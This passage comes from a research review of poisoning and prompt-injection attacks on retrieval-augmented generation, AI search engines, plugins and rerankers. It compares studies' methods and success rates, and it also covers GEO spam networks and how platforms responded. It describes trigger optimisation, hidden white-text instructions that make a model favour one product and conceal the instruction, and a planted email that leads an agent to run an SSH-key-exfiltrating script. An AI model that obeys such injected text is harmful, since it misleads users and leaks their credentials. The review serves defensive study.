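Letting the attacker see the other retrieved documents mattered much more. In another experiment, the attacker had to optimise against documents that GPT-4o-mini invented for each query, and success on MS MARCO fell from 94% to 62%, only 11 points above the unoptimised document. The retriever still returned the planted document for every query, so the whole loss came from generation. The attacker had tuned the payload to work alongside documents that the generator would never read. With BGE, another embedding model, success fell from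 87% to 41%, and retrieval also became less reliable.

### Searching without gradients

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who plants a single document to target one known query. The attacker can't read the collection or inspect any model's internals, but can send text to the embedding model's public interface and get vectors back.

Like Zou and colleagues, they divide the document in two. The attack fragment carries the instructions, which they take as given, and the trigger fragment in front of it exists only to get the document retrieved. If d is the attack fragment, they look for the trigger x that solves

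maximise over x:  cos(E(q), E(x ‖ d))

where ‖ means joining two texts. They use the cross-entropy method, which keeps a table of probabilities for the token at each of ten positions. At first every token is equally likely. The attacker samples 5,000 triggers, scores them all, keeps the best fifth, and shifts the probabilities towards the tokens those contain. Thirty rounds take 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per query with one of OpenAI's models.

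Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 public collections, with 100 queries each. The attack fragment alone never reached the top five results. With a trigger of five to ten tokens, it reached them almost every time on seven of the collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of arguments, were harder, but triggers of about 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80%. On ArguAna, copying the query in front of the payload, as PoisonedRAG does, worked only about 20% of the time. The experiments did not include rerankers or systems that combine embeddings with other search methods, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that these might weaken the attack.

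In the end-to-end tests, an agent answered ten ordinary questions about a real user's mailbox from the Enron corpus, with one malicious email planted per question. In the most serious scenario, the email was designed to make the agent run a script that sent out the user's SSH keys, which give access to other computers. The table shows how often the script ran. In the frozen-context test, the attack fragment was in the context from the start.

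| Model and set-up | Frozen context | End to end, with trigger | End to end, with trigger and copied query |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one agent | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, several agents | 58% | 72% | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini, one agent | 4% | 26% | 22% |
| GPT-4o-mini, several agents | 54% | 42% | 36% |

The frozen-context test underestimated the risk in some rows and overestimated it in others. Retrieval can't explain the differences, because the retriever returned the malicious email every time in these end-to-end tests. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of context, because the frozen version also lacked the trigger and the copied query. The rates come from only ten questions, repeated five times.

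GPT-4o was cautious as a single agent but much less so in a team. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because the agent that runs code gets the script from a teammate it treats as trusted, and never receives the email or the user's question.

### Five attacks under one protocol

Since each of these studies chose its own test conditions, their success rates aren't comparable. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, reran four earlier attacks under a single protocol, with one planted document per query, Contriever as the retriever and Llama 2 7B as the generator. The fifth attack is Qian's own. It rewrites a relevant passage several tokens at a time, rejecting improbable text, and then has a language model add a sentence containing the false claim. These are the results on Natural Questions, with a collection of 361,000 passages:

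| Attack | Document in top ten | Wanted answer appears in the output | GPT-4 judges that the output endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (retrieval only) | 72.3% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 78.6% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| GASLITE | 76.8% | 58.7% | 44.1% |
| Joint-GCG | 81.2% | 78.4% | 62.8% |
| SilentRetrieval | 84.6% | 68.9% | 57.5% |

PoisonedRAG's reported success rate of 97% fell to 48.2% in a later evaluation. About 16 points of the drop come from a difference in scoring. Zou and colleagues counted any output that contained the attacker's chosen answer, even if the output rejected that answer. They also checked their scores by hand and found similar rates, so the effect of scoring probably depends on the generator and the questions too. The rest of the drop reflects several combined changes, including planting one document instead of five. When Qian planted three documents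 instead of one, SilentRetrieval's success rate rose from 57.5% to 69.2%.

Joint-GCG fell from the 92% that Wang and colleagues measured to 62.8%, although they too had planted only one document per query.

These figures also have weaknesses. Qian reimplemented the rival attacks, and two of them do nothing to influence the generator, so their success rates are a poor measure of how well they do what they were designed for. In one control test, the planted document was fully optimised for retrieval but contained no false claim, and GPT-4 still classified 21.3% of the outputs as successes. Some of the successes in the table may therefore not have been caused by the payload.

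### Rank and success

Optimising for similarity would make little sense if a higher rank didn't lead to more wrong answers. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, measured both for five attacks, with one planted document per question. Their own attack presents the false answer as an update. The document admits what people used to believe, invents events that changed the picture, and lists institutions that supposedly agree. CorruptRAG more simply labels the old answer as outdated, either in a fixed template or in a version that a language model has rewritten. AuthChain builds a chain of false evidence and cites an authority. On Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the generator, the results were:

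| Attack | A planted document ranks first | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 90% | 32% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 85% | 47% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 74% | 73% |
| AuthChain | 65% | 83% |
| ToxicRAG | 47% | 88% |

The attacks that ranked highest in retrieval had the lowest success rates. Each figure comes from a single run without a confidence interval, and the attacks may have used different samples of questions. The retrieval measure also counts any planted document, even one made for another question. Lu and colleagues conclude only that stronger retrieval need not mean a higher success rate, and they make no claim about why the models preferred one text to another.

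ToxicRAG's lead over rival attacks calls for caution because its success rate varied between experiments. In a separate test with the same retriever, generator and number of retrieved documents, its success rate on Natural Questions was 71% instead of 88%. That 17-point difference is larger than its lead over the best rival attack in any comparison, which ranged from 0 to 11 points.

The reversal in the table probably comes from differences between the texts. When Lu and colleagues kept ToxicRAG's documents and changed only the retriever, the share of first-place rankings rose from 39% to 73% on Natural Questions, and success rose from 68% to 79%. The other two question sets showed a similar but less regular pattern. Wang and colleagues also found that a planted document had more influence the higher it ranked. A higher rank seems to make any given document more effective, but it can't make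 up for unconvincing text.

### Collections, retrievers and queries

The collections in these experiments range from about a hundred passages to 21 million. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages along with 100 planted ones, so the attacker wrote nearly half the collection. Unsurprisingly, every attack got at least one planted passage into the top five for every question.

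When Qian enlarged the Natural Questions collection from 100,000 passages to 21 million, the share of planted documents in the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the judged success rate fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. Chang and colleagues saw no relation between the size of a collection and the success of their attack, but competition did matter. They measured it as the similarity between the query and the fifth-best genuine document. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.82 for queries where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. The two findings are compatible because adding passages to one encyclopaedia tends to produce closer matches for the same questions, while a huge collection on other subjects offers no competition.

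The experiments also used fixed collections. In a live collection, new pages can push a planted document down the ranking or change what the generator reads beside it. Joint-GCG did worse when its attacker saw the wrong neighbouring documents, which suggests that a change in neighbours can be serious even if the planted document keeps its rank. GASLITE should be less sensitive to new pages because it never uses the collection, and its documents carried over from MS MARCO to the Harry Potter books.

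An attacker without access to the target's embedding model can optimise against a similar one, called a surrogate. Qian optimised documents against Contriever and tested them on five other retrievers, two of them commercial. On average, 64.7% reached the top ten, compared with 84.6% on Contriever. Chang and colleagues found that transfer varied widely. Triggers made with OpenAI's model reached the top five on other models 74% of the time on average, but triggers made with a small Qwen model did so only 10% of the time on OpenAI's. The two sets of results may differ because Qian's documents are whole passages about the right subject, whereas Chang's triggers are short strings of odd tokens, which may exploit quirks of one model. PoisonedRAG's copied question needs no surrogate and worked about equally well on all three retrievers that Zou and colleagues tried.

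To copy the target question into a poisoned document, an attacker has to know its wording. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the target questions, PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%. Qian used a stricter test, in which the system had to keep endorsing the false answer through three rephrasings, and 32.3% of the successful attacks failed it. In a sample of these failures, the most common cause, at 43.5%, was that the new wording changed what the retriever returned. Chang and colleagues' attack lost less than 10 points to paraphrasing on most collections, and they recovered the loss by optimising one trigger for several wordings. But a document optimised for more queries is retrieved less reliably. In Qian's tests, documents optimised for two related queries reached the top ten 76.3% of the time, compared with 58.4% for those optimised for five.

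In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) regard the need to know the user's query as the main limitation of earlier poisoning attacks. In their attack, every planted document begins with a question the attacker chose, and the attacker appends the same question, with an instruction to answer it, to whatever the user types. The retriever then finds the planted documents regardless of what the user asked, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time on average. However, it requires a compromised browser plugin or server between the user and the system, and an attacker who can rewrite every query has far more power than one who can only contribute a document.

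## Web pages written to sway AI search engines

Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker needs no special access to add a document to the open web. AI search engines such as Perplexity use RAG, with an ordinary search engine as the retriever, and include links in their answers. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) tests whether a page's owner can sway these answers. It introduces the term "preference manipulation attack" for text that leads a model to favour the attacker's product over competitors' products. The text can be on a web page or in the description of a plugin, an external service that the model can call.

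A question like "which camera should I buy?" has several reasonable answers, so the attacker only has to sway the model toward one of them. In PoisonedRAG, the attacker has to make the model contradict a known fact.

### Fifty dummy pages

Nestaas and colleagues put 50 dummy pages on their lab's domain, advertising fictitious cameras, books and news stories. Some pages contained a prompt injection in white text at font size 1, instructing the model to mention only that page's product and not to reveal the instruction. The researchers then asked Perplexity and Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search engine, to look up the products on that domain and recommend one. They had only black-box access to both systems.

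In one test with two similar cameras, Copilot always recommended both when there was no attack. When one camera's page carried an attack, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Since Copilot had already been recommending the attacker's camera every time, the gap came entirely from it recommending the other camera less often.

In another test, the fictitious cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Copilot recommended fictitious cameras 34.0% of the time without an attack and 59.4% with one, compared with 57.9% for the real cameras. An unknown seller could thus overcome a famous brand's advantage, at least when its page was already in the context.

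In the plugin tests, Nestaas and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus a choice of plugins for tasks such as fetching the news. Rewriting a plugin's description made the model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose it as a comparable competitor, and in some cases raised its selection rate from 0% to over 90%. The model reads the description of every available plugin, so the attacker has no retrieval step to get past.

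The attack text can also be on a third party's page. Nestaas and colleagues invented several news outlets and used an unrelated page to tell the model to cite only one of them. This worked at most 25% of the time on Copilot, whereas direct attacks, placed on a product's own page, worked 95–100% of the time. The goal was probably harder, since the attack had to stop the model from citing every other outlet. When the third-party page only had to suppress a single news story, success rates were about as high as for direct attacks.

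Third-page attacks on Copilot worked most often when the page came last in the search results. In 80% of the successful attacks, the answer didn't mention the attack page, so a reader couldn't have traced the bias to its source. The outlet that benefited could also have denied any involvement.

### When every seller attacks

If one seller gains from such an attack, competitors have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues had the search engines choose among four competing products and varied how many of the product pages carried an attack. A seller who had not attacked did better by joining in, however many rivals were already attacking. But when all four sellers attacked, the search engines recommended each product less often than when none did.

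This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off when everyone does so. The table gives an example with two sellers and invented numbers. Each cell shows how many of 100 customers the search engine sends to seller A and seller B.

| | B doesn't attack | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't attack | 40 to A, 40 to B | 15 to A, 60 to B |
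| A attacks | 60 to A, 15 to B | 25 to A, 25 to B |

If B doesn't attack, A gets 60 customers by attacking and 40 by not attacking. If B does attack, A gets 25 by attacking and 15 by not attacking. The same is true for B, so both attack and each gets 25 customers, though each would have had 40 if neither had attacked. The other 50 customers get no recommendation.

Nestaas and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus through Perplexity, where it often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks. When choosing among plugins, Claude normally picked a neutral service that gathered news from many sources. One attacking plugin could override this preference, but when several attacked, Claude again chose the neutral service or none at all. GPT-4 Turbo rarely chose the neutral service, so developers of the other plugins always had a reason to attack, although it also selected their plugins less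 often when several attacked.

The size of the collective loss varied between models. The experiments also included no penalty for attacking. If a search engine removed pages it caught using these attacks, attackers might no longer benefit, and the dilemma could disappear.

### Persuasion without instructions

Explicit instructions worked best on web pages, but greeting the search engine by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. For plugins, ordinary praise of a news service had little effect, whereas accusing rival providers of serious crimes worked well. Nestaas and colleagues say that such exaggerated claims succeed without an explicit instruction. However, the example they print ends by telling the model which plugin to use, so it doesn't show whether persuasion alone works.

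The attacks also worked better when their wording resembled the user's question. With a close match, the attacker's camera was the only product mentioned in 36% of answers, compared with 0–9% otherwise.

This makes it hard to separate attacks from marketing. A shop that expects people to search for "the best and cheapest smartphone" may well write that it sells the best and cheapest smartphones. Matching a page to likely searches is normal in search engine optimisation (SEO). A filter that looks for hidden text or embedded commands would find nothing wrong with the page, and the search engine would have to determine that the claim was false to reject it. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages wouldn't help much either, as with PoisonedRAG's false passages.

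### Queries that named the domain

The queries in these experiments listed the products and usually told the search engine to look on the researchers' own domain, which largely guaranteed that the attacker's page would enter the context. Although the search engines were live, the experiments handled retrieval more like a frozen-context test than an end-to-end one.

Nestaas and colleagues used dummy pages that ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so people shopping for a camera were unlikely to receive a manipulated answer. They also avoided describing any real company's products as dangerous on these pages. Because they controlled the competing pages, they could change one page at a time and compare the results.

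But the design leaves out the step that a real seller would find hardest, which is getting a page into the context. For a query like "recommend a camera", the page would have to compete with established shops and review sites. The success rates don't measure how often it would get in, or whether the attack text would hurt its ranking. Nestaas and colleagues acknowledge that an end-to-end attack would also require traditional SEO.

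Later research often made the same assumption. *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* (2026) observes that several newer methods mainly study content that has already reached the ranker or generator. The end-to-end test by Yin and colleagues shows how much this assumption can matter.

Nestaas and colleagues made a partial check with a page that already ranked well. They used their own lab's GitHub page, so only the lab's reputation was at risk, and added a footnote claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab. They then asked about the lab without naming a domain, running ten trials with each of three models on Perplexity. Each model read the page in seven or eight of its ten trials and repeated the claim every time it did. Copilot made a similar claim in all five of its trials.

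This shows that an attack can work in an ordinary search. But a page about a university research group has few competitors, and the Perplexity figures still leave out the trials in which the model didn't read the page. We therefore can't infer how well the attack would work for a new camera shop.

Nestaas and colleagues also looked at how highly a page must rank for Copilot to read it. They asked Copilot about popular topics from 2023 and checked where each page it read ranked in Bing's ordinary search results. In half of the searches, Copilot read at least one page that ranked below tenth, too low for the first page of results. An attacker's page may therefore not need a top position.

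An attacker may still need legitimate methods to get a page into the model's context. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites Chen et al. (2026), who found that AI search engines' retrieval systems remove traditional SEO tricks, but that manipulation aimed at the generator still works.

### Rewriting honest pages

Many businesses now pay for generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to make AI search engines mention or cite their pages. Much of it involves rewriting honest content, for example by adding statistics, quotations or a more authoritative tone. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine such methods on more than 1,900 queries in six areas, including shopping, news and debates, and measured whether the model cited the rewritten document earlier in its answer.

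Only three of the 54 combinations of method and area brought a statistically significant improvement with GPT-4o-mini, all in product recommendation, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method moved retail products up by 0.36 places on average. Putting a document first in the context moved it up by 2.77 places, so ranking well by traditional means mattered much more than the wording.

These results don't contradict the 2024 experiment, because Puerto and colleagues deliberately left out attacks. They also gave the documents directly to the model, so they didn't measure whether rewriting a page helps it get retrieved. The first position was best in their tests, whereas third-page attacks on Copilot worked best from the last position. Honest content and injected instructions may benefit from different positions.

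Puerto and colleagues also tested what happens when several sellers rewrite their pages. The average gain shrank as more sellers did so and approached zero when all of them had. This outcome is milder than the prisoner's dilemma because the sellers waste their effort but don't lose recommendations.

### Testing live search engines in 2026

BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his personal website that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim, according to eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026). Futurism reports that Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled. Other chatbots sometimes noted that the article might be a joke, but seemed to stop after Germain added that it was not satire. Gizmodo found that Google and ChatGPT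 later dropped the claim from their answers. However, a claim saved in an assistant's memory could outlast such a correction.

Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, ran a more systematic test on ten AI search platforms. They first collected 17,211 citations to see which websites each platform cited most. They then opened ordinary accounts on some of these sites and published articles about an invented concept, using distinctive names, phrases and numbers so that they could recognise their material in later answers. Eight of the ten platforms cited the articles within seven days.

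The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. In matched tests on subjects with little competition, one article on a preferred site had more effect than 20 posts on less favoured ones. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citations within a week.

Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts on five sites, and one AI search platform cited a post within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the service can work but not how often.

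Unlike the 2024 experiment, these tests included retrieval, but they avoided harm in much the same way, by using subjects that nobody else writes about. A search for an invented concept has almost no other pages to return, so success there is weak evidence about searches for cameras or medical advice, where many pages compete. A more realistic test would have to mislead people who were looking for real information.

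Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and then write a long report. Their attacker adds a comment to a page that search engines already return, such as a popular Reddit thread, rather than trying to get a new page ranked. They considered it "ethically unacceptable" to put poisoned content on the live web, so they let the agents search the real web, intercepted the results, and added about 13 words promoting an invented product whenever the chosen page appeared. Real pages still competed for a place in the context, and the public never saw the false text.

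Co-STORM, an open-source agent, retrieved the chosen page in 60.6% of runs. Its final report mentioned the invented product in 50.6% of those runs, or 30.7% of all runs. Zhang and colleagues call retrieval the bottleneck. That is right for citations, because Co-STORM cited the altered page every time it retrieved it. For mentions, failure after retrieval was at least as likely as failure to retrieve the page.

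The method assumes that moderators would leave the comment in place and that the search engine would include it in the short extract it gives the agent. It also works only when researchers can intercept an agent's searches, which ruled out the commercial systems from OpenAI and Google. For those systems, Zhang and colleagues could only count how often they cited user-generated pages. The share was 12.1% for Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% for OpenAI Deep Research, so the risk may differ greatly between products.

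### A market for recommendations

Paid manipulation already exists on a large scale. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, then used the accounts that published them to trace a wider network on three Chinese content platforms. They argued that they could be sure an article was paid for only if they had ordered it themselves. They identified 1,985 accounts with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles by looking for signs of coordination, such as several accounts promoting the same obscure brand on the same day.

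The accounts had almost no human audience. On Bilibili, the study's main platform, the median account had nine followers. Most of the articles promoted ordinary goods and services, and a growing share were rankings with the client at the top. One campaign for a bicycle brand used 188 accounts to publish 1,185 articles, many of which called the brand the "king" of the market, above four "queens". Baidu's AI assistant repeated this hierarchy in two of three answers about road bikes.

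Tang and colleagues then put shopping and similar questions to nine assistants from China and the US. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The figure rises to 20% if every cited page that named a client is counted, but that includes genuine news coverage. In a separate set of questions, eight of the assistants named the client in 52% of answers and a leading competitor in 68%.

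The abstract of *GEOHunter* presents this as evidence that the promotion is effective, a stronger claim than the data support. Some clients might have appeared in the answers anyway, and the assistants named clients with many articles no more often than those with few. When a client had a record of regulatory penalties, most answers mentioned the penalties. Tang and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper that they measured exposure to the articles and not their effect.

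An AI search engine can also retrieve a page without helping the page's author. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that when AI answers used pages in which a brand ranked itself first, 83% of the answers left that brand out.

### How search companies and regulators responded

Microsoft acknowledged the problem after Nestaas and colleagues reported it in March 2024, and said it was building more protection. Google has since changed its rules. A spam update in May 2026 covered its AI-written search answers, according to Corbeels (2026), in *Google AI Spam Policy*. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, reports that the policies now prohibit attempts to manipulate those answers. In October, Google added a new category of spam in user-generated content (Montti (2026), in *Google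 Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam*). The same month, Google's John Mueller warned against using self-serving rankings to do well in AI search, saying the company's systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*).

The 38% fall in citations that Rijo reports suggests that Google's AI answers already rely less on such pages. Zhang and colleagues found that removing all user-generated content blocked their attack but made the agents' reports worse. Tang and colleagues instead recommend that assistants treat articles from a coordinated group of accounts as a single source, so that publishing the same claim a hundred times would add little weight to it.

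In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast in China showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. China's internet regulator then began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and later named malicious GEO marketing as a form of data poisoning.

In the network that Tang and colleagues were tracking, the number of accounts publishing promotions each month didn't fall after the broadcast, but the style of the promotions changed. Top-ten lists and similar rankings fell from 50% of promotional articles on Bilibili in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. The bicycle campaign changed within a few days that September. Many of its new articles warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading, and then offered to explain where the brand really stood.

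## Product recommendations tested with and without retrieval

The tests on live search engines couldn't show how often a manipulated page would get into the context against strong competitors. In an offline catalogue, researchers can edit any product and rerun the same search. Yin and colleagues did this in May 2026 with seven published attacks that try to get a seller's product recommended (preference manipulation attacks, a term introduced for web pages). They concluded that the threat is narrower than earlier studies had reported. Their figures support this for some of the attacks, but not for the most successful ones.

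### The pipeline and the attacks

The products and queries came from ESCI, an Amazon dataset in which people have labelled how well each product fits a query. Yin and colleagues used 200 queries for each of two retrievers, BM25 and a dense retriever. BM25 scores a product by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight, while the dense retriever compares embedding vectors. With each retriever, the reranker narrowed ten candidates to five for the generator, which recommended three.

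Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, served as both reranker and generator. As the reranker, it read all ten descriptions in one prompt and wrote out a new order. An injected instruction could therefore mislead the reranker as well as the generator.

For every query, Yin and colleagues attacked the product that the reranker had put in tenth place and, in a separate run, the one in sixth. Without an attack, the generator could recommend neither, since it read only the top five. They recorded whether the attacked product met each of the three conditions that a seller has to meet: it is still in the retriever's top ten (retrieval survival), it is in the reranker's top five (reranking exposure), and it is among the three recommendations (generation success).

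In the frozen-context runs compared here, Yin and colleagues skipped only the retriever. They placed the edited product by hand at its original rank among the ten candidates, then ran the reranker and generator as usual, so by design 100% of edited products survived retrieval.

The seven attacks fall into three families. An instruction override adds the same text to any product's description, telling the model to treat that product as the most relevant.

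In three other attacks, a language model writes the added text and revises it after seeing the resulting ranking. Two are versions of CORE, which *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduced. CORE-reason adds an argument comparing the options and concluding in favor of the attacker's product, and CORE-review adds an invented customer's account of trying the options. The third is TAP, a tree search that tries several variations at once and keeps the best. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) adapted it from jailbreaking to product ranking.

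The remaining three, SRP, STS and RAF, use gradients to find a 30-token string that promotes the product. RAF comes from *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?* (2025). Yin and colleagues optimised the strings for all three using the weights of Qwen3-8B, the model they were attacking.

### Results for products in tenth place

The table shows how often the retriever still returned the edited product, and how often the generator recommended it.

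| Attack | BM25: retrieved | BM25: recommended, frozen context | BM25: recommended, end to end | Dense: retrieved | Dense: recommended, frozen context | Dense: recommended, end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 50.5% | 41.0% | 12.0% | 68.0% | 46.0% | 17.5% |
| CORE-review | 89.5% | 51.5% | 46.5% | 95.0% | 58.5% | 47.0% |
| CORE-reason | 91.0% | 44.5% | 48.0% | 98.5% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
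| TAP | 89.5% | 57.0% | 39.5% | 87.0% | 56.5% | 41.0% |
| SRP | 74.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 79.5% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 78.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | 75.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| STS | 66.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 76.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

On average, the retriever still returned 79.9% of the edited products. The instruction override lost the most because its text is unrelated to the query and dilutes the description. Retrieval explains only part of the drop. BM25 still retrieved about half the edited products. That loss alone would have cut success from 41% to about 21%, but success fell to 12%. The reranker also placed only 31% of the retrieved edited products in the top five, compared with 65% in the frozen-context run.

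When TAP's text reached the generator, the generator almost always recommended the product. With BM25, the text reached the generator for 40.5% of queries, and the generator recommended the product for 39.5% of all queries. Nearly all of TAP's failures therefore happened before the generator, most of them at the reranker.

CORE-reason did better end to end than in the frozen context. Its template leads the writing model to repeat the customer's query several times, and retrievers give higher scores to text that overlaps with the query. The gain with BM25 was only 3.5 points, or seven queries out of 200. For products in sixth place the gains were larger, from 57.0% to 63.5% with BM25 and from 55.0% to 75.5% with the dense retriever.

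### Frozen-context tests can err in both directions

Most earlier studies had no reranker and gave all the products directly to the generator. Yin and colleagues also tested this version in an experiment on position. The next table compares it with the other two versions for products in tenth place, with results averaged across the two retrievers.

| Attack | Generator alone | With reranker, retrieval frozen | End to end |
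|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction override | 11.0% | 43.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-review | 30.2% | 55.0% | 46.8% |
| CORE-reason | 30.5% | 49.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 77.5% | 56.8% | 40.3% |
| SRP | 1.2% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| RAF | 2.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| STS | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% |

Testing the generator alone greatly overestimated TAP's success and underestimated that of both versions of CORE. The instruction override also did slightly better in the full pipeline. The reranker amplified CORE and the override because their text caused it to move the product towards the front, where the generator was more likely to choose it. The reranker can also filter out attacks. In a separate comparison with retrieval frozen, passing on only its top five products instead of all ten lowered TAP's success by 17 points and hardly affected the override.

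For products in sixth place, the average over all seven attacks and both retrievers was 32.9% with retrieval frozen and 33.1% end to end. The averages were close only because the frozen-context result was far too high for the instruction override and too low for CORE. Testers can't apply a standard correction to frozen-context results, because the size and direction of the error depend on the attack.

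Yin and colleagues also didn't test whether retrieval could help attackers whose products ranked below the top ten. Every target was already among the ten retrieved products, so an edit could only keep it there or push it out. An edit that repeated likely queries might have moved a product from fifteenth place into the top ten.

*SAGEO Arena* has a similar limitation. In this test of honest rewriting, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 171,003 web documents through a full pipeline. They chose documents that had already passed the reranker, so the share passing it started at 100% and could only fall. Rewriting the body text lowered that share by 16% on average. The share retrieved in the top 20 started at 58% and could have risen, but it fell by 9%. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) points out that such rewrites can still look beneficial in a fixed-context test.

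### The reranker and the generator favour opposite positions

To isolate the effect of position, Yin and colleagues swapped the attacked product between sixth and tenth place in the list of ten, leaving the other eight products where they were. They gave each list both to the reranker and directly to the generator.

When the instruction override was applied to products originally in tenth place, the reranker put the product in its top three 31.2% of the time from sixth place and 66.2% from tenth. The generator recommended it 13.0% of the time from sixth place and 11.0% from tenth. For CORE-review, moving the product from sixth to tenth raised the reranker's rate from 43.5% to 61.5% and lowered the generator's from 40.2% to 30.2%. The generator recommended the product more often from sixth place for every attack, while the reranker put it in the top three more often from tenth for every attack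 except one gradient attack, where the rate didn't change.

This may explain why the override did so much worse end to end, even when the retriever returned it. The frozen-context run always put the product in tenth place, where the reranker was easier to mislead, whereas the real retriever could put it anywhere in the top ten. The two preferences can also combine to help an attacker. A product that is only just retrieved enters near the bottom of the list, where it can more easily mislead the reranker, and if the reranker moves it to the front, it is also well placed to influence the generator. Yin and colleagues compared only two positions, so the pattern may not hold across the whole list.

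### Is the threat narrower than reported?

A seller in tenth place who used CORE-reason got the product recommended for about half of the queries, which is still a serious weakness. That rate is well below those Jin and colleagues reported for CORE, which put its target first 80.3% of the time and in the top three 86.6%, averaged over four models. Retrieval and reranking can't explain the gap, because CORE reached the top three only about 30% of the time in Yin and colleagues' tests when they gave the products directly to the generator. The two studies used different models, products and prompts. Yin and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B to write the attack text, whereas Jin and colleagues used much larger models such as GPT-4o.

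The gradient attacks support the conclusion even less. Yin and colleagues say that these attacks collapse in the full pipeline, but the attacks had already scored 2.5% or less in the frozen-context runs with the reranker, and about 1–2% against the generator alone. The retriever still returned about three-quarters of the edited products. Because the attacks were already failing at the task they were designed for, their failure in the full pipeline is little evidence of whether retrieval would stop a stronger gradient attack.

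The prompt may explain the failure. *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of promoting a product, with no retrieval stage. It measured rank gain on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first. Gradient attacks that were optimised on the ranking model's own weights, but not on the prompt used in the test, gained 0.03 or less, while TAP gained 0.18. When Nimase and colleagues rescored one set of SRP's texts with their own evaluation script instead of the one released with the attack, the gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05. The two scripts differed in prompt wording, product format and number of product orders, so they couldn't attribute the fall to any one of these. Yin and colleagues adapted their generator's prompt from earlier studies, so a similar mismatch may have weakened the gradient attacks in their tests.

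Nimase and colleagues suggest optimising a gradient attack on the deployed prompt as a direct test. To attack a full pipeline, the attacker would also have to optimise for the retriever and reranker. Joint-GCG showed in question answering that optimising for both the retriever and the generator can prevent most retrieval failures.

Yin and colleagues did not re-optimise any of the seven attacks end to end. They mainly used the published settings, but ran STS's search for half as long to save computation. A sample of 50 queries suggested that a longer search would seldom have helped. CORE and TAP revised their text using the ranking model's output, without feedback on whether the retriever would still return the product. CORE-reason did best end to end even though it had not been tuned for retrieval, as its repeated queries came from its template.

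An attacker who knew about the retriever could make simple changes, such as putting a likely query in front of the override text, as PoisonedRAG does with its false passages. Yin and colleagues say a successful attack needs text that stays close to the query and works at every stage and in different positions, but they didn't build an attack on these principles. Their end-to-end figures therefore show how existing attacks perform in a pipeline they weren't designed for, and a seller who adapted one could do better.

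Kim and colleagues show how much such tuning can matter, at least for honest rewriting. Rewriting only the body text lowered the share of documents cited in the answer from 50% to 47% on average. When they rewrote the titles, other metadata and body text with each stage of the pipeline in mind, the share cited rose to 58%, and the share retrieved in the top 20 rose from 58% to 75%.

### One model and one kind of product search

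Yin and colleagues chose Qwen3-8B partly because they considered it highly vulnerable to attack. Their earlier results suggest otherwise for the combination they used, an instruction override against a model that ranks a whole list at once. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on lists of four passages from a standard set of web searches. The passage containing the override ranked first 38% of the time with Qwen3-8B, but at least 97% of the time with Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1-mini.

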